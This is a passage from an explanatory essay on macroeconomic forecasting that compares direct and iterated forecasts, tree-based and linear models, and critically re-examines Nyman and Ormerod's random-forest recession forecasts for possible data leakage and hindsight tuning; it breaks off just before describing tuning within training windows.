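An iterated forecast uses a model that predicts one quarter ahead to produce a forecast for next year. The forecaster treats the first prediction as data, uses it to predict the second quarter, and so on. A direct forecast instead uses a separate model for each horizon, relating today's predictors to growth *h* quarters later.

Iterating makes better use of the data if the one-quarter model is right. Suppose growth follows an AR(1) with a φ of 0.35, estimated from 250 quarters of data. For a forecast three quarters ahead, the correct coefficient on the current gap between growth and its mean is 0.35³, or 0.043. Estimating φ and cubing it gives a standard error of about 0.02. Regressing growth directly on its value three quarters earlier gives a standard error of about 0.07, larger than the coefficient. But if the one-quarter model is wrong, iterating compounds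 the mistake, and the direct forecast may be more accurate despite its larger standard error.

*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested both approaches on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. The table shows the mean squared error of the direct forecasts divided by that of the iterated forecasts, averaged over the series.

| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
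|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

For output and employment, direct forecasts were no better than iterated ones at short horizons and clearly worse at two years. They did better for prices, but the advantage disappeared once the models had twelve lags, which suggests that four lags were too few. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct ones may be more accurate if the model is misspecified.

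Direct forecasting is nevertheless standard in machine learning. One reason is that iterating a model with outside predictors also requires forecasts of those predictors, as *Forecasting with a Panel Tobit Model* (2021) explains. A model that predicts growth from share prices, for example, would also need a forecast of next quarter's share prices. If the model is nonlinear, using the expected value of a predictor can also give the wrong forecast. If share prices are equally likely to rise or fall by 10 percent, their expected change is zero, so a model in which only falls matter would predict no effect, even though a fall is possible.

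This also affects how to read published comparisons, because researchers often make the benchmark autoregression direct as well, as Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues did. In Marcellino and colleagues' results for all 170 series, direct autoregressions had a mean squared error 5 to 10 percent higher than iterated ones at 24 months. A flexible method that only matched the iterated autoregression would therefore have an RMSE ratio of roughly 0.95 to 0.98 against the direct one.

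### Why nonlinearity could matter more at long horizons

Recent growth provides useful information for predicting growth one quarter ahead, and a linear model captures most of that information. It is almost gone after a year, so a forecast that far ahead has to rely mostly on other variables, preferably ones that change slowly. For example, if the ratio of private debt to GDP has a φ of 0.98, 92 percent of its gap from the average remains after a year.

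Households and firms can carry a lot of debt for years without slowing growth if their incomes and the value of their assets keep rising. After a shock, the same debt can force them to cut spending or sell assets, and banks may stop lending. The effect of debt on growth therefore depends on whether a shock occurs, and a linear model misses this kind of relationship.

In the following made-up example of 100 quarters, high debt matters only when share prices fall:

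| Share prices | Private debt | Number of quarters | Growth a year later | Linear regression | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Low | 40 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Rise | High | 40 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fall | Low | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall | High | 10 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

*Growth and forecasts in percent.*

High debt has no effect in the 80 quarters when share prices rise, and lowers growth by 5 points in the other 20. The linear regression has only one coefficient for debt, so it averages the two effects and subtracts 1 point whenever debt is high. It therefore underestimates the slump and predicts stagnation after harmless falls in share prices. The tree first splits the quarters by whether share prices rose or fell, then splits those with falling prices by debt, which separates the slumps from the rest.

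A linear regression could match the tree if the forecaster added a variable for "high debt and falling share prices". But the forecaster would have to know which combination to add, and 130 predictors form 8,385 pairs. A tree searches for such combinations automatically.

Some evidence suggests that real economies behave like this. Nyman and Ormerod found that a random forest explained much more of growth a year ahead than least squares did with the same financial and debt variables, and they inferred that the relationship was considerably nonlinear. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues examined when nonlinear methods had an advantage over linear ones, using forecasts of five US variables from 1980 to 2017. At horizons of 9 to 24 months, the gain in R-squared was about 18 percentage points larger when economic uncertainty at the time of the forecast was one standard deviation higher, about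 7 points larger when financial conditions were one standard deviation tighter, and about 10 points larger when house price growth was one standard deviation lower.

The link to house prices nearly vanished in the last 20 years of the data, even though those years include the 2000s housing crash. Nonlinearity also helped more in expansions than in recessions. The linear forecasts in the example above are wrong in calm quarters too, so nonlinearity could help in expansions even if its main use is to predict how shocks spread.

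Slow-moving variables can also become more important at long horizons without any nonlinearity. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* supports the nonlinear account, because the influence of forward-looking variables such as housing starts on its unemployment forecasts nearly doubled before every recession. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026), which presents a hybrid of boosting and linear regression, found a more mixed pattern. Before the pandemic, the best predictor of unemployment was past unemployment at one quarter ahead and banks' willingness to lend at two quarters ahead. The lending measure worked almost entirely through the linear part of the model, so a traditional model could have used it too.

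### What a few hundred quarters can support

A forecast error has three parts, in the breakdown that Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues use:

forecast error = approximation error + estimation error + unpredictable shock

Approximation error comes from using the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. Estimation error comes from fitting the model to limited data. Flexible methods reduce approximation error but usually increase estimation error, so they need enough data for the reduction to outweigh the increase.

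Simulations in *LGB+* show how much this matters. The table gives the out-of-sample R-squared when a third of the variation is predictable, so the best possible forecast would score about 0.33.

| True relationship | Observations | Least squares | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 250 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Half linear, half nonlinear | 250 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
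| Half linear, half nonlinear | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Nonlinear (sine and logarithm) | 250 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Nonlinear (sine and logarithm) | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

US quarterly data provide about 250 training observations. With that many, least squares was the most accurate of the three methods in the simulations, even when half of the predictable variation was nonlinear. Real conditions are probably harder. Since 1990, the SPF panel has predicted less than 5 percent of the variation in growth three quarters ahead. Even if 5 percent were predictable, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about a tenth of what the simulations assume. The simulated observations are also independent, unlike successive quarters.

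Slow-moving variables make the shortage worse. If the debt ratio has a φ of 0.98, 250 quarters of data are about as informative about its average as two or three independent observations. The persistence that makes debt attractive for long-horizon forecasts also means history contains very few separate episodes of high and low debt.

Recessions are scarce too. Nyman and Ormerod count 23 quarters of negative US growth since 1968, and most fell in a handful of recessions. In real data, ten quarters of high debt and falling share prices, like those in the example, might all come from one or two crises. Many other variables would also have been at unusual levels in those quarters, so the algorithm could easily split on one that had nothing to do with the slump.

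A forest's forecasts are averages of outcomes in its training data, so they also have to stay within the range of those outcomes. It can't predict a slump deeper than any it was trained on. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović stress this limit because UK hours worked moved far outside their usual range during the pandemic. Boosted trees can sometimes predict values outside the range, although the three write that the limit applies to boosting too. Suppose growth is normally 3 percent, but 0 percent when either credit is tight or house prices are falling, and the two have never happened together. Boosting with one-split trees adds up the two effects and predicts −3 percent when they coincide. But boosted trees can't continue a trend, because once a predictor passes its last cutoff, further changes in it don't affect the forecast.

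The limit seldom matters for growth several quarters ahead, because a good forecast stays close to the average anyway. It matters more for unemployment in a deep recession.

Finally, trees are an inefficient way to represent a straight line. A linear regression on one predictor needs only a constant and a slope, and estimates both from the whole sample. A tree approximates the line with a series of flat steps. If the predictor is spread evenly over its range, four steps capture 94 percent of the variation along the line, but they require four averages and three cutoffs, and each average uses only a quarter of the data. Goulet Coulombe notes in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* that a forest may use up its splits on such a line before it captures any subtler pattern.

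Chi and colleagues tested how much nonlinearity adds once a model has enough shrinkage. Their networks have a setting that can make every unit linear, so the researchers could compare linear and nonlinear versions of the same network. Shrinkage was essential, while nonlinearity improved the forecasts only slightly. But most of their results are for unemployment one month ahead, where persistence is strong and nonlinearity should help least.

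### Adding straight lines to boosting

One remedy is to let the model use straight lines where they fit. Goulet Coulombe's macroeconomic random forest of 2020 puts a small linear regression at the end of each branch instead of an average. The forecaster has to choose the variables in that regression beforehand. LGB+, which builds on the boosting program LightGBM, makes the choice during the fitting:

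1. Start with the average outcome as the forecast.
2. Draw a random subset of the training quarters and calculate the current errors.
3. Fit a small tree to these errors.
4. From a random selection of predictors, pick the one most correlated with the errors, and fit a straight line to them: r = α + βx.
5. Add a fraction η of the tree to the forecast, and separately a fraction η of the line. Compare the two results on the quarters left out in step 2, and keep the more accurate one.
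6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.

The final forecast is the sum of all the lines and trees the algorithm kept. The algorithm adds each line only in small steps, so the linear part resembles a lasso, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many to zero. Goulet Coulombe recommends averaging several runs because the random draws affect the outcome.

The comparison in step 5 can be unreliable with 250 quarters, because few quarters are left to judge the candidates. A simpler variant therefore skips the comparison and adds one line after every block of 5 to 20 trees. The two variants performed about equally well in the simulations.

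In the US application, a further step corrects for forecasts that stay too close to the average. It regresses the training outcomes on the fitted values and rescales the forecasts by the resulting slope. This could make forecasts worse at long horizons, where a good forecast should stay close to the average and a model's fit to its training data tends to overstate how much it can predict.

With 250 observations and the same low signal as before, LGB+ had an R-squared of 0.27 on the linear relationship and 0.10 on the nonlinear one, compared with 0.22 and 0.04 for ordinary boosting. On the mixed relationship, it came within 0.01 of least squares, and it did slightly better than least squares when the signal was twice as strong. The hybrid thus recovers much of the accuracy that trees lose on linear relationships, but in Goulet Coulombe's US forecasts before the pandemic, its clearest gains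 came one quarter ahead, where past values are most informative.

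## What did the untuned random forest tests of 2016 and 2020 find?

Nyman and Ormerod had far fewer observations than the 250 in those simulations. They trained their first forests on about 80 quarters of data and did not adjust the settings to suit so small a sample. In both of their papers, the forests still beat least squares at horizons of three to six quarters, although the simulations suggest that such forests should struggle to do so.

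### Predictors, lags and default settings

The two papers share a short list of predictors. The 2016 list included the three-month Treasury bill rate, the yield on ten-year government bonds, the quarterly change in share prices, and private debt as a share of GDP. In 2020, Nyman and Ormerod split private debt into household and corporate debt and added public debt. They chose the monetary variables because Friedman and Schwartz had largely blamed the Federal Reserve for the severity of the Great Depression. They singled out household debt because newer research had linked it to recessions.

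The 2020 test used each predictor's value at the forecast origin and one quarter earlier to forecast growth four quarters ahead. The forecast for 1990Q2, for example, used data for 1989Q1 and 1989Q2. Debt figures come out several months late, so Nyman and Ormerod ran the test twice, once with the actual figures and once with the last two quarters filled in by an autoregression. The scores were almost the same. The second run accounts for the publication delay, but not for later revisions to debt or GDP.

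Both papers score US forecasts against the third estimate of growth. The UK database had third estimates only from 1997, so the 2020 paper uses the latest figures for earlier years.

The forests ran in the R package *randomForest*, whose defaults are 500 trees and a third of the predictors at each split. R Documentation's *Classification and Regression with Random Forest* also gives a default minimum of five observations in each final group. Nyman and Ormerod averaged 100 such forests, or 50,000 trees, for every forecast in the 2020 paper, which removes most of the noise from the random draws. A Python version gave virtually identical results.

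Even with default settings, the number of predictors affects how many the forest tries at each split. Six variables with two dates each make 12 columns, and the package tries four of them at each split. Four variables make eight columns, and it tries only two.

### The scores

As explained earlier, Nyman and Ormerod's score is the adjusted R-squared from a regression of actual growth on the forecasts.

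| Test | Quarters ahead | Random forest | Least squares | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 paper | 3 | 0.149 | lower | 0.009 |
| US, 2016 paper | 6 | 0.091 | lower | – |
| UK, 2016 paper | 3 | 0.246 | – | – |
| UK, 2016 paper | 6 | 0.290 | – | – |
| US, 2020 paper | 4 | 0.243 | 0.032 | about zero |
| UK, 2020 paper | 4 | 0.293 | 0.093 | – |

*Adjusted R-squared. The US tests cover 1990Q2–2016Q2 in the 2016 paper and 1990Q2–2010Q4 in the 2020 paper.*

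One quarter ahead, the forest was no better than the SPF panel. Three quarters ahead, it explained about 15 percent of the variation in US growth, while the panel explained almost none. The 2020 result is even stronger, with the forest doing about as well four quarters ahead as the panel does one quarter ahead.

The UK scores in the 2016 paper rise with the horizon, when they should fall. The difference could be chance, because with about a hundred quarters an R-squared of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.07, and the two scores are only 0.044 apart. Leakage that grows with the horizon could also produce this pattern.

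Nyman and Ormerod also removed predictors one at a time to see which ones mattered in 2020.

| Predictors left out | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.293 |
| Change in share prices | 0.228 | 0.265 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.223 | not in the model |
| Public debt | not in the model | 0.274 |
| Household debt | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Corporate debt | 0.246 | 0.292 |
| Household and corporate debt | 0.116 | 0.092 |

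*Adjusted R-squared four quarters ahead.*

Either kind of private debt could largely replace the other, but leaving out both lowered the score by half in the US and by two-thirds in the UK. Nyman and Ormerod took this as evidence that private debt was a major cause of the Great Recession and that public debt played no causal role. The UK figures don't support such a sharp contrast, since leaving out public debt lowered the score more than leaving out corporate debt did. A variable can also improve forecasts without causing the outcome being forecast.

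### What R-squared leaves out

A policymaker has to use the forecast as it stands, but R-squared rates it after a correction that nobody could have made at the time. The regression behind the score is

growth = a + b × forecast + v

where v is the part of growth that the forecast cannot account for. Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives the forecast error:

growth − forecast = a − (1 − b) × forecast + v

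Least squares makes v average zero and have no correlation with the forecast. The mean squared error therefore has three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × Var(forecast) + Var(v)

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) derived this breakdown in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. The first part penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and the second penalizes forecasts that swing too much or too little. R-squared depends only on the third part, so Mincer and Zarnowitz did not consider it a generally useful measure of accuracy.

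Suppose growth in three periods is 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the forecasts are −2, 2 and 6 percent. R-squared is 1 because a straight line through the forecasts fits growth exactly. But the mean squared error is 6, nine times that of a constant forecast of 2 percent.

If the forecasts are right on average, their content, in Galbraith's sense, follows from R-squared and the slope:

content = R² × [1 − ((1 − b) / b)²]

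Content equals R-squared when the slope is one, and is zero when the slope is one half. If the slope is positive but below one half, the forecast is less accurate than the constant, however high its R-squared. The formula uses the ordinary R-squared, which is slightly higher than the adjusted one.

| US forecasts | Ordinary R² | Slope b | Content | RMSE ratio to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
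| 2016 paper, 3 quarters | 0.157 | about 0.67 | about 12% | 0.94 |
| 2016 paper, 6 quarters | 0.100 | about 0.55 | about 3% | 0.98 |
| 2020 paper, 4 quarters | 0.252 | 0.79 | about 23% | 0.87 |

At six quarters, the forest's squared error was thus only about 3 percent below that of a forecaster who predicted average growth every time. The slope has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is not statistically distinguishable from one half, at which the uncorrected forecasts would be no more accurate than predicting average growth. The correlation at six quarters is clearly above zero by the usual test, as Nyman and Ormerod say, but a policymaker could have used it only by knowing in advance to shrink the forecast's swings by almost half.

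The 2020 figure can be checked from the published regression, which has 83 quarters, a slope of 0.794 with a standard error of 0.152, a constant of 0.442 and a residual standard error of 2.151:

1. The variance of v is 2.151² × 81/83 = 4.52.
2. The variance of the forecasts is 2.151² / (0.152² × 83) = 2.41.
3. The penalty for the wrong swings is (1 − 0.794)² × 2.41 = 0.10.
4. If growth averaged 2.4 percent, the forecasts averaged (2.4 − 0.442) / 0.794 = 2.47 percent. Squaring that difference adds less than 0.01.
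5. The mean squared error is therefore about 4.62. The variance of growth is 4.52 / (1 − 0.252) = 6.04, and 4.62 is 23 to 24 percent less than that.

So the 2020 forecasts were informative even without correction, and by a wide margin for growth a year ahead.

### How much rests on 2008 and 2009

The 2020 paper lists the forecasts it made for the Great Recession using estimated debt data. The table compares their squared errors with those of a constant forecast of 2.4 percent, roughly average growth.

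| Quarter | Actual growth | Forecast from four quarters earlier | Squared error, forest | Squared error, constant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008Q1 | 0.96 | 2.33 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 2008Q2 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2008Q3 | −0.51 | 2.49 | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 2008Q4 | −6.34 | 1.17 | 56.4 | 76.4 | 20.0 |
| 2009Q1 | −5.49 | −2.54 | 8.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 |
| 2009Q2 | −0.74 | −3.10 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
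| 2009Q3 | 2.24 | −2.46 | 22.1 | 0.0 | −22.1 |
| 2009Q4 | 5.55 | 1.34 | 17.7 | 9.9 | −7.8 |
| Sum | | | 122.0 | 169.2 | 47.2 |

*Growth in percent at an annual rate. Forecasts and outcomes from Nyman and Ormerod. A positive gain means that the forest was more accurate.*

Over all 83 quarters, the forest's squared errors total about 118 less than the constant's. These eight quarters account for 47 of that, or 40 percent. The forecast for 2009Q1 alone gained more than 47, but the other seven together lost part of that gain because the forest kept predicting a slump after the economy had begun to grow again.

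The 2020 result does not depend entirely on this episode. In the other 75 quarters, the forest's squared error was still about a fifth below that of a constant forecast. Nyman and Ormerod report that the forest predicted growth below 1 percent for several quarters around the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, slightly late in both cases, and that it never predicted a recession that did not happen.

At six quarters, by contrast, the forest's 3 percent gain over the constant in the 2016 test depended on a single forecast. Growth from 1990 to 2016 had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the constant's squared errors over 105 quarters sum to roughly 555, and 3 percent of that is about 17. For 2009Q1, the forest predicted −2.63 percent, which gives a squared error of 8.2, compared with 62.3 for the constant. That difference of 54 is about three times the gain over the whole sample, so the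 constant was more accurate over the other 104 quarters combined. The same is true of the quarters outside 2008 and 2009.

The warning would also have been less useful than later descriptions suggest. In a 2018 newspaper column, *At long last, economists appreciate that private debt was the catalyst*, Ormerod wrote that their algorithms could have predicted the 2008 recession in the middle of 2007. But the four-quarter forecasts from 2007 were for growth of 1.2 to 2.5 percent in every quarter of 2008, including the one in which output fell at a rate of more than 6 percent. The six-quarter forecast for that quarter was 2.07 percent. The forest instead predicted a recession in 2009. The 2020 paper also says this warning came eighteen months ahead, although it prints forecasts for only four quarters ahead.

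### Did the forest learn from the recession it forecast?

The case for an eighteen-month warning therefore rests largely on the forecast for 2009Q1, whose training dates are in doubt. Read literally, the main text of the 2016 paper includes the collapse of 2008Q4 in that forecast's training data.

This mistake is easy to make when each row of a table holds one quarter's growth and the older values of the predictors. The analyst fits the forest on all the rows above the current one, including those whose growth was still unknown at the forecast origin.

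The abstract of the 2016 paper suggests otherwise. In it, Nyman and Ormerod describe training the forest on data through 1990Q1 and forecasting one, three and six quarters ahead. If they did this, the first six-quarter forecast was for 1991Q3, and the training data included no growth after 1990Q1. The 2020 paper also describes a proper gap, with training through 1989Q2 for a forecast of 1990Q2. *Understanding Recessions with Machine Learning and AI*, a set of Bank of England conference slides by Nyman and Ormerod (2018), gives the same gap at the end of the sample, with training through 2009Q4 for a forecast of 2010Q4. At worst, training with this gap includes one quarter of growth that statisticians had not yet published.

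The 2020 forecast for 2009Q1, at −2.54 percent, is almost the same as the one in the 2016 paper. Both tests may have run on code with the same flaw, or a correctly designed test may still produce the warning. Several features of the published numbers fit the first explanation better.

The timing of the forecasts is one reason to suspect that the training sample always ended one quarter before the target. The four-quarter and six-quarter forecasts both plunge in 2009Q1, immediately after the collapse, and such a sample would produce this coincidence at any horizon. In a clean test, a single warning, such as a fall in share prices in 2008Q1, would have lowered the four-quarter forecast for 2009Q1 and the six-quarter forecast for 2009Q3. Both forecasts could plunge in 2009Q1 only if one signal appeared in 2007Q3 and another in 2008Q1. The forecasts of the two earlier recessions are slightly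 late, which also fits a model that receives data on each downturn one quarter after it starts.

It is also hard to see how a clean forest could have produced such a forecast. A forest can only average past outcomes, and before 2008 the deep slumps in its training data were those of the mid-1970s and early 1980s. A year before each of those slumps, short-term interest rates were much higher than in early 2008, and household debt was much lower relative to GDP. By those two measures, the quarters most like early 2008 were in the early 2000s, when growth was mostly positive. Only share prices resembled those before the earlier slumps. Some trees might have split on share prices alone, but a great many trees would have had to predict a deep slump for the average to be −2.54 percent.

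Nyman and Ormerod noticed that when they approximated the forest's behavior during the Great Recession with a straight line, its growth forecasts fell along with the Treasury bill rate. This was odd, because rates had been high before earlier recessions. A forest trained on those decades would more naturally associate high rates with low growth, whereas one whose training data included late 2008 would associate low rates with a collapse.

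The disagreement among the trees also suggests a leak. In the 2020 paper, the standard deviation of the 500 trees' forecasts averaged 1.79 points from 1990 to 2007 and never exceeded 3.31. It was 1.68 for 2008Q4 and jumped to 4.35 for 2009Q1. A single extreme quarter in the training data could cause such a jump, because each tree's random resample includes any given quarter only about 63 percent of the time. If the trees trained on 2008Q4 predicted −6.34 percent and the others predicted 2 percent, the average would be −3.3 percent and the standard deviation 4.0, close to the published −2.54 and 4.35. In practice, the effect would be weaker, because the package usually averages several quarters in each final group. Disagreement could also rise without any leak, if conditions in early 2008 resembled some past booms and some past slumps.

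Leakage would also help explain why the forest beat least squares so clearly. Adding one quarter hardly changes a regression line fitted to 150 others, but a tree can put that quarter in a small group with its closest neighbors. The debt ratios would make this easier because they rose for decades and were near their peak in 2008, so a split at a high level of debt separates recent quarters from the rest. If the training data included late 2008, removing both debt variables would make it harder for the trees to isolate the collapse. The fall in the US score from 0.243 to 0.116 is as consistent with leakage as with Nyman and Ormerod's explanation that debt caused the recession.

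All this evidence is circumstantial, and the written descriptions of the 2020 test still support it. The check in Python doesn't rule out an error, because it would have repeated the error if both programs used the same rows.

### What a rerun would show

Neither paper appears to have public code. The bibliographic index RePEc lists eleven works that cite Nyman and Ormerod's 2016 paper. They include studies of banking crises, recessions in Italy and GDP in Madagascar, but none of the eleven titles suggests a reply or a replication. The index lists one work, on market sentiment and recessions, that cites Nyman and Ormerod's 2020 paper.

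Early press coverage accepted the result without question. In ThinkAdvisor's *Want a Recession Forecast?* (2018), the economist Noah Smith called the result and a Kansas City Fed study of deep learning "highly encouraging" and regretted that such efforts had received so little attention. He did not discuss how the test worked.

The test would be easy to repeat, since yields, share prices, debt ratios and past GDP estimates are all public, and a modern computer can quickly produce 83 forecasts with 50,000 trees each. A researcher would fit the forests three times: on growth through the quarter before the target, through the forecast origin, and through the last quarter published by then. If all three versions predict a slump of about 2.5 percent in 2009Q1, the forest could have given that warning with the data available at the time. If only the first does, the warning depended on growth data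 from after the forecast origin. The six-quarter result would then probably disappear, because without its gain in 2009Q1 the forest was less accurate than a constant forecast. The 2020 result might partly survive, but the rerun would also have to confirm its gains in other years.

The closest independent test comes from the OECD. *Adaptive Trees* (Woloszko, 2020) forecast quarterly growth in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Japan and Italy from 2007 to 2017, at horizons of 3 to 12 months. Its method adapts gradient boosting to a changing economy by giving recent data more weight. The method consistently outperformed both a random forest and ordinary gradient boosting. But for the US, it only matched the OECD's existing statistical model at 3 and 6 months, and its forecasts became uninformative beyond 12 months.

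This makes a useful eighteen-month forecast from an untuned forest more surprising, but it does not refute Nyman and Ormerod, because Woloszko used the OECD model's predictors instead of their short list of rates, share prices and debt. If their forest does forecast usefully that far ahead, the extra information must come from their predictors, since the forest was the weaker method in the OECD's test.

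### Choices that default settings left open

Leaving the forest's settings alone rules out one way of tuning a model after seeing the results, but researchers still choose the predictors, lags, horizon and sample. Nyman and Ormerod stress that they did not try different settings or training windows, and in their 2020 paper they say they did not experiment with longer lags. But they made several other choices that could have affected the results.

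The clearest case is the UK model of 2020, from which Nyman and Ormerod dropped both interest rates after "initial screening". They don't say what data the screening used. If it included the test period, the UK score of 0.293 comes from predictors chosen using the same quarters they were tested on. In the US model, they left out the bond yield and public debt. In the paper, they report almost identical results with either or both included. In their conference slides, they call this "minimal pruning" of variables that made no difference to forecasting performance, and add that leaving out these two slightly improved it. The effect on the US score was therefore small, but forecasting performance did guide the choice.

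The 2020 test also used a four-quarter horizon instead of three and six quarters, two private debt variables instead of one, and different lags. These changes make it impossible to tell why the US score rose from 0.149 at three quarters to 0.243 at four, when a longer horizon should have lowered it. The 2020 paper refers to successful four-quarter forecasts for 1990 to 2017 in the earlier work, but the 2016 paper reports results for one, three and six quarters.

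The 2016 test ran to 2016Q2, but the later one stops at 2010Q4 because, Nyman and Ormerod explain, the economy had clearly emerged from the recession by then. That endpoint suits a study of the recession's causes, but a test of forecasting ability should also cover the long, calm expansion that followed, when a constant forecast was hard to beat. If the forest had merely matched the constant from 2011 to mid-2016, its overall advantage would have slipped only from about 23 to 21 percent. But it could have done much worse. Interest rates stayed near zero for years after the crisis, and a forest that had learned to associate such rates with 2009 might have kept wrongly predicting slumps.

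Hindsight may have influenced the choice of predictors. Nyman and Ormerod say that they selected the monetary variables on theoretical grounds, without first checking whether the variables predicted recessions. But they support splitting private debt in two with research from 2018, a decade after a crisis that had drawn economists' attention to household debt. A forecaster in 1990 would have had less reason to include it. In the 2018 column, Ormerod anticipated the objection that this was like generals fighting the last war, and conceded that the next crisis might come from something completely different.

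## How can a comparison avoid tuning with hindsight?

Nyman and Ormerod left the forest's settings untuned because tuning them would have made the exercise unlike a real forecasting situation. Such tuning can make a useless model look informative, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The best of many useless models

Suppose a researcher tries several versions of a model of US growth, each exactly as accurate in the long run as forecasting the average. Over 105 quarters, some will do better than the average by luck. Growth has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the same as the forest's in the 2016 test.

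Let *g* be the gap between a forecast and average growth. The forecast's content is zero when the slope of growth on the forecast is one half. At that slope, growth differs from its average by *g*/2 + *v*, where *v* is unrelated to the forecast.

1. The gain in one quarter is the average's squared error minus the model's: (g/2 + v)² − (v − g/2)² = 2gv.
2. The variance of g is 1.4² = 1.96, and that of v is 2.3² − 1.96/4 = 4.80. The gain therefore has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1.96 × 4.80) = 6.13.
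3. Averaging over 105 quarters reduces this to 6.13/√105 = 0.60, which is 11 percent of the variance of growth.

The measured content of a single useless model has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 unrelated, useless versions would on average appear to have a content of about 21 percent. Real versions share data and produce similar forecasts, so the bias is smaller. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

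| Versions tried | Unrelated scores | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| 100 | 28 | 20 | 9 |

*Average apparent content of the best version, in percent, when the true content of every version is zero.*

Two forests that differ only in the size of their final groups will have highly correlated scores, but changing the predictors or lags can alter the forecasts much more. Picking the best of 20 similar settings would create an apparent content of about 7 percent, more than twice what the forest achieved six quarters ahead in Nyman and Ormerod's 2016 paper. With 20 different sets of predictors and a correlation of 0.5, the apparent content would be 15 percent, more than the forest's 12 percent three quarters ahead. Nyman and Ormerod report no such search, but anyone who tries to improve on their result with the same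 105 quarters will face this bias.

Searching helps if some versions really are better, because those are more likely to score highest. But the winner's score is still too high on average, so a researcher needs to choose the version using one set of data and test it on another.

### Default settings as a research design

Using the defaults avoids the search. It also makes a study easy to repeat, because the name and version of the software package specify every setting. But packages have different defaults. The table's values for R's *randomForest* come from RDocumentation, those for *ranger*, another R package, from *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023), and those for Python from scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* page.

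| Default for forecasting a number | *randomForest* | *ranger* | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors tried at each split | a third | square root of the number | all |
| The same, with 16 predictor columns | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Minimum observations in a final group | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Trees | 500 | 500 | 100 (10 before version 0.22) |

Nyman and Ormerod's three-quarter test of 2016 had 16 predictor columns, from four variables at four dates each. An untuned forest in Python would have tried all 16 at every split. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this is equivalent to bagged trees, an older method without the random choice of predictors. Nyman and Ormerod explain in a footnote that the Python check of the 2016 results copied R's defaults as far as possible, so it did not test whether this mattered.

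The more trees a forest has, the less its forecast depends on the random draws. In the 2020 test, individual trees' forecasts had an average standard deviation of 1.79 points before 2008. The forest's forecast would therefore have a random error of 1.79/√10, or 0.57 points, with ten trees and 0.08 points with 500. A researcher with a small forest could improve its score by rerunning it with different random draws and keeping the best run.

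The minimum group size matters most when there is little to predict. Suppose a forest has one predictor and the outcome is pure noise. If the trees grow until each group holds a single observation, each tree forecasts the outcome of the most similar past quarter in its resample. The most similar quarter overall is in 63 percent of the resamples, so it gets a weight of 0.63 in the forest's forecast. The next gets 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, the one after that 0.09, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to 0.46, so the forest's mean squared error is 46 percent higher than that of the average. With at least five observations in every group, no past quarter could have a weight above one fifth, and the increase would be at most 20 percent. Both increases are smaller with several predictors, because the trees then differ more and their errors partly cancel.

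*A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) finds no theoretical guarantee for the default settings of random forests. Leo Breiman, who invented the method, used simulations to settle on considering a third of the predictors at each split, while scikit-learn's documentation cites a later empirical study to support considering all of them. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) calculated new defaults for six algorithms from their results on 38 data sets. Default settings are therefore also tuned, but on other people's data, which are probably much more predictable than growth a year ahead.

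Defaults also suit some methods better than others. Forests are usually not very sensitive to their settings. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* reviews research showing that the number of predictors tried at each split has little effect on accuracy, although one study found the default either optimal or too small. Boosting is more sensitive, especially to the number of steps. Chi and colleagues found that held-out data were critical for choosing a neural network's structure and preventing overfitting. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) cites evidence that tuning often matters more than the choice of algorithm. Few studies directly compare tuned and untuned versions on macroeconomic data, but a comparison run entirely at default settings would probably favor forests over boosting and neural networks.

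Many studies fall between the two approaches. *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) tuned the number of trees, their depth and the minimum number of observations needed for a split, and left the other settings at their defaults. One of the forests it selected had 400 trees with at most four levels of splits, so each tree could sort the data into no more than 16 groups.

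A researcher who uses default settings is still free to choose the variables, their transformations, the sample and the target. These choices can change the forecasts more than the settings do. Nyman and Ormerod made one such choice when they screened predictors for the UK.

### Tuning inside each training window

A forecaster in 1995 could have tuned a model on data up to 1995. A test can copy this by repeating the search at every forecast origin:

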